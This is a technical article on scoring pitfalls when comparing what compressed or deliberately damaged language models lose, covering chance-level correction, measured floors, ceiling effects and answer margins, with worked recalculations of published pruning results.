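# Chance levels, ceilings and pass marks in comparing what damaged language models lose

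## What is compared when a damaged model is tested

Engineers often make large language models cheaper to run by deleting some of their weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or storing them less precisely. Researchers also damage models on purpose to find out what the damaged parts did. Both groups usually test the model on several benchmarks (fixed sets of questions with known answers) before and after the damage, and conclude from the scores which abilities are robust and which are fragile. Whether that conclusion holds depends a good deal on how each benchmark is scored.

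Suppose a model knows the capitals of 80 countries out of 100. On a true-or-false test with one question per country, it gets those 80 right and guesses about half of the other 20 correctly, so it scores 90%. If it has to write each capital down, a guess almost never succeeds, and it scores 80%. The model is then compressed until it knows only 20 capitals. Its true-or-false score falls to 60% (the 20 it knows, plus half of the other 80) and its written score falls to 20%. It has kept two thirds of its original true-or-false score but only a quarter of its original written score. If the tests were labelled "recognising facts" and "recalling facts", a reader could easily conclude that compression spares recognition and destroys recall, even though both drops come from the same 60 forgotten capitals.

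That case is invented, but real models show the same pattern, and guessing is not the only cause. In *The Benchmark Illusion*, Wen, Sun and colleagues (2026) tested Qwen3-8B, an open model with about 8 billion weights, on the same questions before and after removing half of the weights in its layers. Relative to the accuracy the model could lose in each format, the average drop was 0.21 when it had to write the answer and 0.05 when software compared the probabilities it gave to four options. Asked when the Azores were discovered, the intact model wrote "Around 1427". The damaged model wrote "the 15th century", which was marked wrong even though 1427 is in the 15th century, but it still favoured the correct option when given the choices. Because the drops were already scaled to each format, the damage probably did affect writing an answer more than picking one.

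Developers often rely on multiple-choice scores to show that a compressed model still works, then put it in a product where users don't supply answer options. Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, advise deployers to choose a compression method by the profile of abilities it preserves. This advice is sensible unless the profile partly reflects how the tests are scored, in which case following it is risky.

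Researchers who study how models work inside use damage much as neurologists use brain injuries. If deleting a component ruins arithmetic but leaves factual recall intact, perhaps the component does arithmetic. For these researchers, a difference that comes from the scoring doesn't count, because it isn't a difference in the model. People who deploy models can worry less about the cause. If a product needs answers in an exact format and the damaged model keeps breaking that format, the product works less well for its users even if the content of the answers is still correct.

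### Kinds of damage and their doses

Damage here means any change that degrades a trained model. The intact model is the model before that change, and the dose is the amount of damage.

Pruning removes weights, usually by setting them to zero. Some methods zero the individual weights that seem least useful, while others follow a regular pattern such as 2:4, which zeroes two of every four neighbouring weights. The dose is the share of weights removed, called sparsity. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) used 50%, a common choice, in its comparison of compression methods.

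Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits, so each weight can take fewer distinct values. The dose of damage rises as the number of bits falls. Four bits allow 16 values, while two bits allow only 4. Engineers commonly reduce models from 16 bits per weight to 8 or 4, but the experiments in *The Asymmetric Harms of LLM Compression* (2026) went down to 3 and 2.

Layer removal is a blunter way to damage a model. A language model passes text through a stack of layers, each of which adjusts the output of the layer before it. Layer removal deletes some of these layers and connects the remaining ones directly, and the dose is the number or fraction removed. In *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of the Deeper Layers*, Gromov, Tirumala and colleagues (2024) could remove roughly half of Llama-2-70B's 80 layers before its question-answering scores collapsed. They also retrained the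 model briefly after the cut, a step they call healing. Retraining repairs part of the damage, so a dose means little unless the experimenter also reports whether and how the model was retrained.

A dose of one kind of damage cannot be converted into a dose of another. In *UniComp*, Llama-3.1-8B solved 76.8% of the GSM8K mathematics problems when intact, 73.3% after 4-bit quantization with AWQ, and 19.5% after 50% pruning with Wanda. Even the same percentage of pruning can do very different amounts of damage. In *Language model capabilities fail in a shared, predictable order*, Wang and Bagci (2026) removed half the weights of Qwen2.5-7B in two ways and measured perplexity, which rises as a model gets worse at predicting ordinary text. Perplexity rose by 30% when they chose the weights with Wanda, which uses both the size of the weights and the strength of the signals reaching them, and more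 than a hundredfold when they chose by size alone.

Wang and Bagci therefore set most of their doses by effect. For each kind of damage, they looked for the amounts that left about 95%, 85% and so on down to 8% of the intact model's ability on a separate set of calibration questions. Comparing two kinds of damage requires a step like this, but comparing two abilities within one damaged model does not, since both abilities received the same dose. Most of the problems with scoring arise in this second comparison.

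### Three ways to score an answer

**Option likelihood.** The evaluator gives the model a question and a fixed set of possible answers, and the model generates nothing. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, describe the procedure as their widely used software, the Language Model Evaluation Harness, carries it out. The software appends each option to the question in turn and adds up the log-probabilities that the model assigns to the option's tokens (words or pieces of words). For a question x and an option a with tokens a₁ to aₘ, this is

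log P(a | x) = log p(a₁ | x) + log p(a₂ | x, a₁) + … + log p(aₘ | x, a₁, …, aₘ₋₁).

The option with the highest total log-probability counts as the model's answer. Each extra token lowers the total, which favours short options, so evaluators often divide the total by the option's length. The answer margin is the gap between the correct option and its strongest rival. An answer is marked correct if this margin is positive, however small it is. Because the model doesn't write anything, it cannot ramble, refuse or break a format.

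**Option letter.** The prompt lists the options as A, B, C and D, and the model has to give a letter. Software often compares the probabilities of the four letters instead of letting the model write one. Unlike the first method, this requires the model to match letters to options, and a model can know the answer without being able to do that. *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) followed one model, OLMo-7B-0424, through its training. On the exam benchmark MMLU, the model's scores by letter stayed at chance until it had read about 400 billion tokens, while its scores by answer text were already informative.

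Whether a model scores higher when tested by answer text or by letter can depend on the model. On the science questions of ARC-Challenge, Biderman and colleagues measured 38.0% by answer text and 26.6% by letter for GPT-NeoX-20B, but 56.7% and 81.3% for the stronger Mixtral-8x7B. Damage might well remove a model's ability to answer by letter before it removes the knowledge, so a fall to 25%, the chance level on a four-option test, would be poor evidence of forgetting.

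In a **free-answer** test, the model writes its own answer, often after several lines of reasoning, and a program marks it. For a mathematics problem, the marking program extracts the final number and checks that it equals the reference answer (exact match). For code, it runs what the model wrote against unit tests, which are small checks that the output is correct, and the code must pass them all. Both rules produce a thresholded score, which reduces a matter of degree to right or wrong, so an answer with a slip in the last line gets the same mark as a page of nonsense.

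The measured loss also depends on how answers are scored. Ning and colleagues scored GSM8K both strictly, accepting only the number after a set marker, and flexibly, searching the text more broadly for numbers. Pruning changed the gap between the two scores. On the programming benchmark HumanEval, they compared pass@1, which credits the model only if its first program works, with pass@100, which credits it if any of a hundred attempts works. Pruning harmed pass@1 more than pass@100.

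The table shows how six benchmarks common in studies of damaged models are usually scored. Blind guessing among k options earns about 1/k of the marks, a score called the chance level.

| Benchmark | What it asks for | Usual scoring | Options |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | Option letter | 4 |
| HellaSwag | The most plausible continuation of a passage | Option likelihood | 4 |
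| PIQA | Practical, physical common sense | Option likelihood | 2 |
| BoolQ | Yes-or-no questions about a passage | Option likelihood | 2 |
| GSM8K | Grade-school mathematics word problems | Free answer, exact match on the final number | None |
| HumanEval | Short Python functions | Free answer, unit tests | None |

The table can list only what is usual for each benchmark, because a benchmark's name does not fix its scoring. The experiments in *From Understanding to Generation* (2025) recast GSM8K and HumanEval as multiple-choice and likelihood tests. Gromov and colleagues also ran MMLU with the model writing out its reasoning before it answered. The intact Llama-2-70B scored about 43% that way, against about 69% without the written reasoning.

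### From unequal loss to separate abilities

The intact model's score on a benchmark is the baseline. Most comparisons divide the damaged model's score by this baseline to get the raw retention, as Ning and colleagues and von Rad and colleagues do. Both examiners in the invented case also reported raw retention. It does not account for guessing, whereas chance-corrected retention subtracts the chance level from both scores before dividing.

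After 50% pruning with Wanda, Llama-3.1-8B had an average raw retention of 83.7% on the knowledge benchmarks in *UniComp* and 40.2% on the reasoning benchmarks. Von Rad and colleagues call this pattern a knowledge bias and suggest that a model's representations of static knowledge are comparatively resilient to compression.

Readings of this kind often rest on the argument that if the same damage leaves ability A nearly intact but badly impairs ability B, then A and B depend on different parts of the model. This unequal loss is called a dissociation. Gromov and colleagues apply the argument to layers, and take stable question-answering scores as a sign that the deleted layers were not needed for storing knowledge.

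The reasoning comes from the study of brain injury. People with aphasia, a loss of language usually caused by a stroke, can often still do other kinds of thinking. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (2023) uses this as evidence that the brain's language network does not support non-linguistic thought. It recommends judging language models' linguistic skill separately from their reasoning.

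Neuropsychologists put more weight on a double dissociation, in which a second patient shows the reverse pattern. *Vocabulary and the Brain* (2016) gives the example of some patients who can speak but not sing, and others who can sing but not speak. The reverse case rules out the explanation that one ability is simply easier to disrupt than the other. Studies of compression tend to lack a reverse case. In *UniComp*, the multiple-choice knowledge benchmarks held up best under every type of compression, as one would also expect if those benchmarks were just harder to fail.

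The last step of the argument is shaky even when the losses are real. In *Artificial Aphasias in Lesioned Language Models* (2026), damaging a model's attention components caused different language symptoms from damaging its feed-forward components, so location matters to some extent. But in *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (2026), a search for damage that would reproduce two classic forms of aphasia, Broca's (halting speech) and Wernicke's (fluent speech with little sense), found two heavily overlapping sets of attention heads, so different deficits came largely from the same parts.

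The earlier steps can fail too, and they fail more quietly. Wang and Bagci point out that the supposedly fragile task is usually a free answer under exact match, while the supposedly robust one is usually multiple choice with a chance level of 25% to 50%. The score scale can then create a dissociation through a floor, a ceiling or a threshold:

- A multiple-choice score cannot fall far below the chance level, so an ability that has vanished still earns a quarter or a half of the marks.
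- When the intact model finds a test very easy, early damage can weaken the ability without changing any answers, so the loss appears late.
- When a long answer earns credit only if every part of it is right, small errors in the parts multiply into a large loss.

One of the three benchmarks in *UniComp*'s reasoning group, GPQA-Diamond, shows the effect of a chance floor. It consists of difficult science questions with four options each. The pruned Llama model fell from 33.3% to 23.3% on it, a raw retention of 70%, compared with a retention of 25% on GSM8K. Von Rad and colleagues attribute the higher retention to the multiple-choice format, and they are very likely right, since blind guessing would have scored 25% on GPQA-Diamond.

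## Finding the floor and correcting for it

In *UniComp*, the intact Llama model scored only 8.3 points above the guessing level on GPQA-Diamond, so most of the score that the pruned model kept was never evidence of ability. To correct for guessing, an evaluator has to subtract the score that a model with no relevant ability would get. Finding that score takes care, because it isn't always one divided by the number of options.

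### The guessing model

Suppose a model knows the answers to a share p of the questions on a test with k options per question, and guesses blindly on the rest. It gets every question it knows right, plus one in k of the others, so its expected score is

s = p + (1 − p)/k.

Solving for p gives

p = (s − 1/k) / (1 − 1/k).

Dividing the damaged model's p by the intact model's p cancels the term 1 − 1/k, which leaves

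chance-corrected retention = (damaged score − 1/k) / (baseline score − 1/k).

In the invented case of the 100 capitals, the true-or-false score fell from 90% to 60%. Subtracting the chance level of 50% from each score leaves 40 and 10 points, a retention of one quarter, which now agrees with the written test. Wang and Bagci use the same ratio. They set the chance level at 1/k for multiple-choice and yes-or-no questions, where k is the number of possible answers, and at zero for all other questions.

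Examiners make an equivalent correction to people's scores by subtracting a proportion of the wrong answers from the number of right ones (Frary, 1988, *Formula Scoring of Multiple-Choice Tests (Correction for Guessing)*). The usual formula is R − W/(k − 1), for R right answers, W wrong answers and k options per question. On a four-option test, a blind guesser gets on average three questions wrong for each one right, so the formula deducts one point for every three wrong answers. If the candidate answers every question, dividing the result by the number of questions gives exactly the p above. A model scored by option likelihood can't leave a question blank, as a person can, so on any single test the correction never changes which of two models comes first. It matters when someone compares tests with different floors or divides one score by another.

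Test theorists have long doubted the formula's assumption that people either know an answer or guess at random. Lord (1974), in *Formula Scoring and Number-Right Scoring*, called it "usually totally implausible". An older review, *Survey of Studies on Correction for Guessing and Guessing Instructions*, lists factors that weaken it, including partial knowledge, habits of choosing certain positions and the ability to rule out some options, all of which occur in language models.

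The correction for chance counts partial knowledge as full knowledge of fewer answers. A model that can only rule out two of the four options on every question scores 50%, which the formula converts to knowing a third of the answers, though the model can't answer any question with certainty. Suppose an intact model knows 60% of the answers outright, and damage reduces each of these to a choice between two options. Its score falls from 70% to 40%, and its chance-corrected retention is 0.33. If it had to write the answers, it might retain almost nothing. The correction has worked properly, since some knowledge did survive, but the two tests would still give different estimates of how much.

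False beliefs have the opposite effect. *The effect of misinformation, partial information, and guessing* (1980) shows that a misinformed candidate always has a lower expected score than a completely ignorant one. Damaged models seem to make errors of this kind. When the models in Wang and Bagci's experiments chose wrongly, they picked the most familiar wrong option 48% to 62% of the time, compared with the 33% expected if they had guessed evenly among the wrong options. Suppose a damaged model still knows 40% of the answers, picks an attractive wrong option on half of the remaining questions, and guesses among four options on the rest. It scores 47.5%, and the formula gives an estimate of 30% for its knowledge.

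For these reasons, it is safer to read chance-corrected retention as a position on a scale from 0 (the floor) to 1 (the intact model's score) than as the share of facts that survived. If retention is 0.3 on one test and 0.35 on another, we can't tell from those figures which ability suffered more.

### A pruned Llama model, recalculated

The correction can considerably change the conclusions of a published study. In *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning*, Shrestha, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) asked how far a model can recover from losing layers when only one large graphics processor and a modest amount of training data are available. They worked mainly with four instruction-tuned models of 2 to 8 billion weights. In the main experiments, they removed about a quarter of the layers (8 in Llama-3.1-8B). One of their methods, Block Influence, removes the layers whose output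 differs least from their input. They then retrained the pruned models, either on Alpaca and Dolci, two public sets of prompts and answers, or on the same prompts with answers written by the unpruned model.

They tested seven multiple-choice benchmarks by option likelihood and four benchmarks on which the model writes its answer: GSM8K, two sets of programming problems and XSUM, a summarization task. Training on the unpruned model's answers worked best. Even so, the models typically retained close to 80% or more of their multiple-choice scores but in most cases less than 65% of their written-answer scores. Llama, pruned by Block Influence and retrained on the unpruned model's answers to Dolci, retained an average of 90% on multiple choice and 63% on written answers. These percentages are not corrected for chance.

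A less successful version of the same model, trained on the ordinary Alpaca answers, is the clearest example of what raw retention can hide. Shrestha and colleagues report both its scores and its retentions, so dividing each score by its retention gives the baseline. For the multiple-choice tasks, these baselines agree to within 0.001 with those in *Reassessing Layer Pruning in LLMs* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study with matching scores for this pruned model.

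| Benchmark | Chance level | Baseline | Pruned model | Raw retention | Chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.50 | 0.800 | 0.718 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| ARC-Easy | 0.25 | 0.818 | 0.610 | 0.75 | 0.63 |
| HellaSwag | 0.25 | 0.592 | 0.420 | 0.71 | 0.50 |
| WinoGrande | 0.50 | 0.739 | 0.539 | 0.73 | 0.16 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.25 | 0.517 | 0.284 | 0.55 | 0.13 |
| MMLU | 0.25 | 0.680 | 0.242 | 0.36 | −0.02 |
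| OpenBookQA | 0.25 | 0.338 | 0.202 | 0.60 | −0.55 |
| GSM8K | 0 | 0.792 | 0.252 | 0.32 | 0.32 |

By raw retention, MMLU held up slightly better than GSM8K. After the correction, the model keeps about a third of its GSM8K performance and no measurable performance on MMLU. HellaSwag and WinoGrande have nearly equal raw retentions, but their corrected retentions differ because WinoGrande has only two options, so most of its apparent retention was guessing. PIQA also has two options but still keeps 0.73, which suggests that its robustness in this model is real. OpenBookQA's −0.55 looks absurd mostly because the assumed chance level is wrong.

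A model that scores at chance may still have the knowledge being tested. Shrestha and colleagues took a Llama model pruned by Block Influence and retrained it on the unpruned model's answers to the Alpaca prompts. Its MMLU score was then 0.657, almost as high as the baseline. About 50,000 general-purpose prompts are unlikely to have taught it 57 exam subjects from scratch. The comparison with the model that scored 0.242 is imperfect, because the two studies used different sample texts to choose the layers and may not have removed the same ones. But that model had probably lost the ability to answer in the required way rather than its knowledge of the exam subjects.

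Another pruned version of Llama did much worse. Lu and colleagues removed the eight layers with the smallest weights, a method called Magnitude-L1, and retrained the model on Alpaca. It scored 25.0% on MMLU, 26.3% on HellaSwag, 28.5% on ARC-Easy, 48.8% on WinoGrande and 54.1% on PIQA, and well below 25% on ARC-Challenge and OpenBookQA. Shrestha and colleagues list its average raw retention on these seven multiple-choice benchmarks as 0.47, which could be mistaken for keeping half its ability. Its average chance-corrected retention, excluding OpenBookQA, is 0.00.

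Blind guessing on all seven benchmarks would give an average raw retention of 0.52, higher than this model's. On these benchmarks, the average raw retention must therefore be well above one half to be evidence that anything survived.

### Why the floor is not always 1/k

Using 1/k as the chance level assumes that a model without the relevant knowledge spreads its choices evenly, or at least independently of where the right answers are, but damaged models often do neither.

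**Option length.** Likelihood scoring favours short options unless the software corrects for length. Even with a correction, *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* (2025) finds that the likelihood on HellaSwag still varies with length after division by the number of bytes. *Strong Teacher Not Needed?* (2026) divides by the number of characters on HellaSwag, ARC-Easy, PIQA and OpenBookQA, whose options differ considerably in length. A model that can no longer use the question will tend to pick the option that is most likely as text. Its score then depends on how often that option is correct, which may be above or below 1/k.

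Lu and colleagues' results seem to include a strong case of this. Eight of their pruned models, from three different families, were so badly damaged that they averaged about 30% across eight benchmarks. All eight scored between 12% and 14% on OpenBookQA, about half the nominal chance level. They scored between 19% and 23% on ARC-Challenge and between 52% and 57% on PIQA. These scores are too consistent to be bad luck. They would make sense if the software compared the options' total log-probabilities, and the most probable text was usually the wrong answer on OpenBookQA but the right one slightly more than half the time on PIQA.

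**Unbalanced labels.** Suppose 62% of the answers on a yes-or-no test are yes, roughly the share in BoolQ. A model that always answers yes scores 62%, and one that always answers no scores 38%. If the baseline is 85% and the evaluator subtracts 50% for chance, the model that always answers yes appears to retain 0.34 of an ability it no longer has. Wang and Bagci found that damaged models' yes-or-no answers drifted towards the more common label.

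Some models favour an answer letter whatever its content. In *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance* (2024), one way of testing GPT-2 gave almost perfect accuracy on questions where A was correct and almost zero on the others. A model that always answers A gets a score equal to the share of questions whose answer is A. Favouring one letter may be why two of the badly damaged Vicuna models in Lu and colleagues' study both scored exactly 22.95% on MMLU, even though they had lost different layers.

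Damage can create or strengthen a preference for certain answer positions. Khan, L and Misri (2026), in *Bits or permutations?*, gave two small Qwen3 models the same questions with the options in several orders, so that each option appeared once in every position. They measured how unevenly each model's choices were spread across positions, from 0 (evenly) to 0.75 (always the same position). The 0.6-billion-weight model scored 0.15 at 16 bits and 0.53 at 4 bits. Random noise of the same size also produced a strong preference in one of two trials, so the preference may have little to do with quantization as such.

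Each correct answer appeared in every position, so a model that always chose the same position would score exactly 25% in this experiment. Position preference still hid some of what the 4-bit model knew. With a single order of options, it scored 35.1% against a baseline of 49.4%, a chance-corrected retention of 0.41. When Khan and colleagues averaged each option's probability over four orders to cancel out the preference, the 4-bit model scored 47.8% against a baseline of 54.8%, and retention rose to 0.77. At 3 bits, averaging raised the score only from 25.4% to 26.0%, so the model's knowledge was no longer usable in this format. A correction for chance can't distinguish knowledge hidden by a position preference from knowledge that is no longer usable.

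A model that has to write its answer may produce something that is not one of the k options. If the marking program counts this as wrong, the score can fall far below 1/k. A model that gives a valid answer to a share v of the questions, and guesses blindly on those, scores v/k on average.

Liu, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Do Emergent Abilities Exist in Quantized Large Language Models*, reported an apparent recovery that this may explain. LLaMA-30B, quantized to 2 bits, scored 3.7% on MMLU with no worked examples in the prompt and 26.1% with five. They concluded that demonstrations can greatly improve heavily quantized models, but 26.1% is only about one point above chance. The 16-bit model scored 58.4% with five examples, so the 2-bit model's chance-corrected retention was 0.03. A model that guessed would score 3.7% if it gave valid answers to about 15% of the questions, and the 2-bit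 model probably learned from the examples to answer with a letter. On BBH, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, its score rose from 3.8% to 25.3%, and Liu and colleagues themselves describe 2-bit results at this level as near random.

An evaluator who used 25% as the floor in both conditions would get a retention of −0.74 without examples and 0.03 with them, and might mistake the difference for recovered knowledge. It is better to report the share of invalid answers separately. The evaluator could also set the floor to zero for written answers, but this can change which format looks more fragile.

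### Measuring the floor

When the nominal chance level is doubtful, evaluators can measure the floor. The easiest check uses only the answer key. Evaluators compute the score a model would get by always picking A, always picking B, always saying yes, or always picking the longest or shortest option. If any of these scores is far from 1/k, a damaged model could get that score by answering the same way whatever the question.

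A second check removes the question. *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2021) did this with the language model Gopher by comparing the probabilities of the answers alone. Ideally the score is close to chance. A higher score means that something in the options gives the answer away. This check is useful but tends to set the floor too high for a study of damage. An intact model can sometimes reject an option that is false or silly in itself, which is a real ability that damage may remove.

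The third check is to destroy the model. The evaluator raises the dose until the scores stop falling, repeats this with several random seeds, and takes the average score on each benchmark as its floor. This floor automatically includes the effects of option length and label balance. The check is probably the most relevant one for comparisons of damage, because it measures the score that a model tends towards as the ability disappears.

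One destroyed model may keep answering A and another D, though, so testing a single one is not enough. The type of damage can matter too. In Lu and colleagues' experiments, a Llama model that lost randomly chosen layers scored 56.5% on PIQA, and one that lost the layers with the smallest weights scored 54.1%. It's hard to say whether the first model still had a little ability or just different answer biases. If the three checks give different floors, the evaluator should report the retention under each.

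Better test design can prevent some of these problems. Showing each question with its options in every rotation brings the floor back to 1/k for a model that always favours one letter. *Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026), which studies whether quantized models can recognise their own precision, gives all of a question's options the same number of tokens. It also corrects each question format's score for chance, one third or one half, before averaging.

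The floor is even higher when someone tries several prompts and reports the best result. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (2024) proposes comparing that result with the expected best score among several random guessers. On 100 four-option questions, a single guesser averages 25%, but the best of ten averages about 32%. In the paper's experiments with OLMo-7B, on two tasks the best prompt beat ordinary chance but not this stricter baseline. The same correction applies when someone tries many ways of retraining a ruined model and keeps the most successful one.

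### When the baseline is close to the floor

Chance-corrected retention divides by the distance between the baseline and the chance floor. When that distance is small, small errors in the damaged score, the baseline or the floor become large errors in the result. An error of one percentage point in the damaged score changes the retention by 0.01/(baseline − chance). This is 0.02 for Llama on MMLU and 0.11 on OpenBookQA, where the baseline is 0.338.

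The baseline is uncertain too. Lu and colleagues give it a standard error of 0.021, because it comes from a fairly small set of questions. When they removed Llama's last eight layers, the pruned model scored 0.294 on OpenBookQA, which is a retention of 0.50 with a floor of 0.25. With that score held fixed, retention would be 0.96 if the true baseline were two standard errors lower and 0.34 if it were two standard errors higher. The same calculation for MMLU gives a range of 0.88 to 0.91.

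The choice of floor matters even more. In the Llama model with the Alpaca answers, the OpenBookQA score fell to 0.202, and using the chance level of 0.25 as the floor gave an implausible retention of −0.55. Lu's three wrecked Llama models averaged 0.137 on this benchmark. Using that average as the floor gives a much more plausible retention of 0.32, meaning the model had lost about two thirds of its above-floor performance but still scored clearly higher than the wrecked models.

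Setting negative retentions to zero would hide such problems. It would also bias averages upwards, because scores that fall below the floor by chance would no longer offset those that land above it.

A common remedy is to leave out tasks on which the intact model does poorly. Wang and Bagci rescale the intact score so that chance is 0 and a perfect score is 1, and in their main analysis use a task only if the result is at least 0.4. In formula terms, they require

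(baseline − chance) / (1 − chance) ≥ 0.4.

This means a baseline of at least 55% with four options, 70% with two, and 40% where guessing earns nothing. A flat requirement such as 60% would be too lenient on two-option tests and too strict on written ones. The rule applies to a particular model and answer format, so the same benchmark can fail when scored by answer text and pass when the prompt lists the options. In the Llama experiments above, OpenBookQA (0.12) and ARC-Challenge (0.36) fail, and the other five multiple-choice benchmarks pass.

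The 0.4 limit is arbitrary. For one exploratory analysis, Wang and Bagci accept any task on which the intact model scores more than five points above chance, which would readmit OpenBookQA. A stricter limit gives more stable ratios but selects tasks on which the intact model scores higher, and those scores may be too close to the ceiling. It is important to fix the limit before looking at the damaged models' scores, because the choice can decide the result.

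It very nearly does so for the main finding of Shrestha and colleagues. Their best-known Llama result is a gap of 0.27 between 90% retention on multiple choice and 63% on written answers. The table shows how that gap changes with different treatments of the floor.

| Treatment of the multiple-choice scores | Average retention, multiple choice | Gap to written answers (0.63) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw retention, seven tasks | 0.90 | 0.27 |
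| Nominal chance subtracted, seven tasks | 0.76 | 0.12 |
| The same, but with the measured floor for OpenBookQA | 0.83 | 0.19 |
| Nominal chance subtracted, five tasks that pass the 0.4 rule | 0.88 | 0.25 |

Wang and Bagci recalculated the gap across several of the study's results and found that it roughly halved, from 0.27–0.40 to 0.06–0.25. Much of the reduction for Llama comes from OpenBookQA, where subtracting 25% for chance turns a raw retention of 0.77 into 0.11. OpenBookQA has the least credible nominal floor and the least stable ratio, so the halving probably overstates how much of the Llama gap was due to guessing. In Gemma2-2B, pruning barely affected OpenBookQA scores, yet subtracting chance still shrinks the gap from 0.40 to 0.25. Guessing therefore explains a substantial part of the gap in Gemma and a smaller part in Llama. In both models, written answers still lose more than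 multiple-choice ones after the correction.

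## Checking whether the intact model is too close to perfect

Subtracting chance corrects the bottom of the score scale but not the top, where an easy test can hide early damage. The ability tested then looks robust, while one that happens to have a harder test looks fragile by comparison. Wang and Bagci's 0.4 rule, which drops tasks with low baselines, makes this check more necessary because it keeps the tasks on which the intact model scores higher.

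### How an easy test hides early damage

An invented test shows the effect. Suppose every question has a margin, a number for how securely the language model holds the answer. The margins vary from question to question and follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation 1. Damage subtracts the same amount d from all of them. If a question's margin is still above zero, the language model answers correctly. If not, it guesses among four options. The expected score is

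score = 0.25 + 0.75 × Φ(m − d),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard normal distribution below x, so that Φ(0) is 0.5 and Φ(2) is about 0.98. This margin is a simplified relative of the answer margin. Under option-likelihood scoring, a negative answer margin always means a wrong answer, not a guess.

Now take an easy test with m = 2.5 and a hard one with m = 0.5, and apply the same damage to both.

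| Damage d | Easy test, score | Hard test, score | Easy test, chance-corrected retention | Hard test, chance-corrected retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.5% | 76.9% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 95.0% | 48.1% | 0.94 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 76.9% | 30.0% | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 48.1% | 25.5% | 0.31 | 0.01 |

The first unit of damage lowers the easy test's score by less than 5 points and the hard test's by about 29. The next two units lower the easy test's score by about 47 points and the hard test's by about 23. A researcher who stopped at d = 1 would call the ability measured by the hard test fragile, while one who compared d = 1 with d = 3 might say the opposite. Yet both sets of scores follow the same curve, with the hard test starting at the score the easy test reaches after two units of damage.

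Correcting for chance doesn't help, because both tests have the same chance level. It widens the gap between them. At d = 1, the raw retentions are 0.95 and 0.63, and the corrected ones are 0.94 and 0.45.

The easy test's curve is flat at first and then steep. The score falls by 1.3 points per unit of damage at the start and by 30 points per unit at d = 2.5. On a plot of score against dose, this looks like a plateau and a cliff. The damage in the formula grows steadily throughout, so a cliff doesn't have to mean that a critical component broke at its edge.

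The effect of a small dose is especially hard to detect on the easy test. At d = 0.5, the score falls by 1.2 points on the easy test and 14.4 on the hard test. With 300 questions on each test, the standard errors of these drops are about 0.8 and 3.7 points, so the evaluator would report no significant loss on the easy test but an obvious one on the hard test.

The ranking also depends on whether the report uses scores or error rates. One unit of damage multiplied the easy test's error rate more than tenfold (from 0.5% to 5.0%) but only about doubled the hard test's (from 23.1% to 51.9%), which reverses the ranking by scores. After correction for chance, the probit scale, which inverts Φ, would show equal losses here.

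A plateau does not require a baseline near 100%, though. Gromov and colleagues could remove a large share of Llama-2-70B's layers before its question-answering scores collapsed, and its intact MMLU score was only about 69%. If margins follow a single normal distribution, a plateau at that baseline is possible only if removing the first layers does almost no harm, which may well be the case. But the margins could also fall into two clumps. Suppose the model has margins around 2.5 on 60% of the questions and guesses the rest. Its baseline is 69.7%, and one unit of damage lowers it only to 67.0%. With the same baseline and a single normal distribution, the score would drop to 41.9%. The test with two clumps is effectively at its ceiling, but the baseline score doesn't show this.

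### Evidence that margins matter

Wang and Bagci measured each intact model's average answer margin on every task and compared these averages with how early the tasks failed under damage. In every model, tasks with smaller margins tended to fail earlier, with rank correlations of 0.58 to 0.73. Intact accuracy was a weaker predictor than margin in six of the seven models. This makes sense if some tasks are near the ceiling, because in the formula above, tests with m = 2.5 and m = 4 both score over 99%, but the second can take much more damage.

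Tasks also failed in a similar order across the eight models, with a median correlation of 0.946. When Wang and Bagci removed the part of the order that margins predict, the correlation fell to 0.678. Removing the part that intact accuracy predicts lowered it only to 0.921. Margins also improved forecasts of the compressed models' accuracy. A forecast that used only the answer format was off by about 17 percentage points, and adding the intact models' margins reduced the error to 13 or 14.

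They also derive how fragility should depend on the margin. Suppose damage at dose d adds a random amount to each margin, with a typical size σ(d) that grows with the dose. A question stays correct as long as this doesn't push its margin below zero, so its chance of survival depends only on the ratio of its margin to σ(d). For a task with typical margin μ, chance-corrected retention is then some function of μ/σ(d). Separately, their measurements suggest that retention roughly follows

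retention = exp(−n × h(d)),

where h(d) is the strength of the damage, the same for every task, and n is the task's own fragility. Both can hold only if the negative logarithm of retention is a product of one factor for the task and one for the dose, while still depending only on μ/σ(d). A power law is the only function that allows this, which gives

n ∝ μ^(−β) and h(d) ∝ σ(d)^β.

If damage strength grows with the variance of the random amounts, β is 2, so a task with half the margin is four times as fragile.

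Estimates of β for the eight models ranged from 0.74 to 3.07, so the median of 1.95 is weaker confirmation than it looks. Halving the margin makes a task 1.7 times as fragile at the lowest estimate and more than eight times as fragile at the highest. The exponential curve is also an approximation, and Wang and Bagci call the analysis exploratory. The direction of the relationship is much safer to rely on than the exponent.

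Margins poorly predicted which individual facts a model would lose. For questions about capitals and science that the intact models got right, a question's margin correlated with its survival under compression at only 0.09 to 0.13. The answer's frequency in a large collection of training text correlated more strongly, at 0.23 to 0.37. Margins probably did poorly because they compared listed options, while the damaged models had to write their answers. When the damaged models also chose among options, margins on the science questions correlated with survival at 0.55 to 0.66.

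Reward models provide further evidence. They score answers so that developers can train other models or pick the best of several attempts. Shewale, Kumar and Yadav (2026), in *The Vulnerability Window*, quantized eight reward models to 4 bits and tested them on 2,985 pairs of a better and a worse answer. The margin is the better answer's score minus the worse one's. They treat quantization as noise that can move a margin in either direction. If the noise is normal with standard deviation σ, a decision with margin m flips with probability Φ(−|m|/σ), which is 31% for a margin of half a σ, 2.3% for 2σ and 0.1% for 3σ. They found that between 89% and 100% of the flips occurred at margins below 2σ.

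Accuracy can also stay stable despite damage when new errors and new correct answers nearly cancel out. One reward model with a billion weights scored 88.41% before quantization and 88.38% after it, although 119 of its decisions had changed, 60 for the worse and 59 for the better. This isn't quite a ceiling effect, because it requires wrong answers that noise can turn into right ones, and a near-perfect model has few of those.

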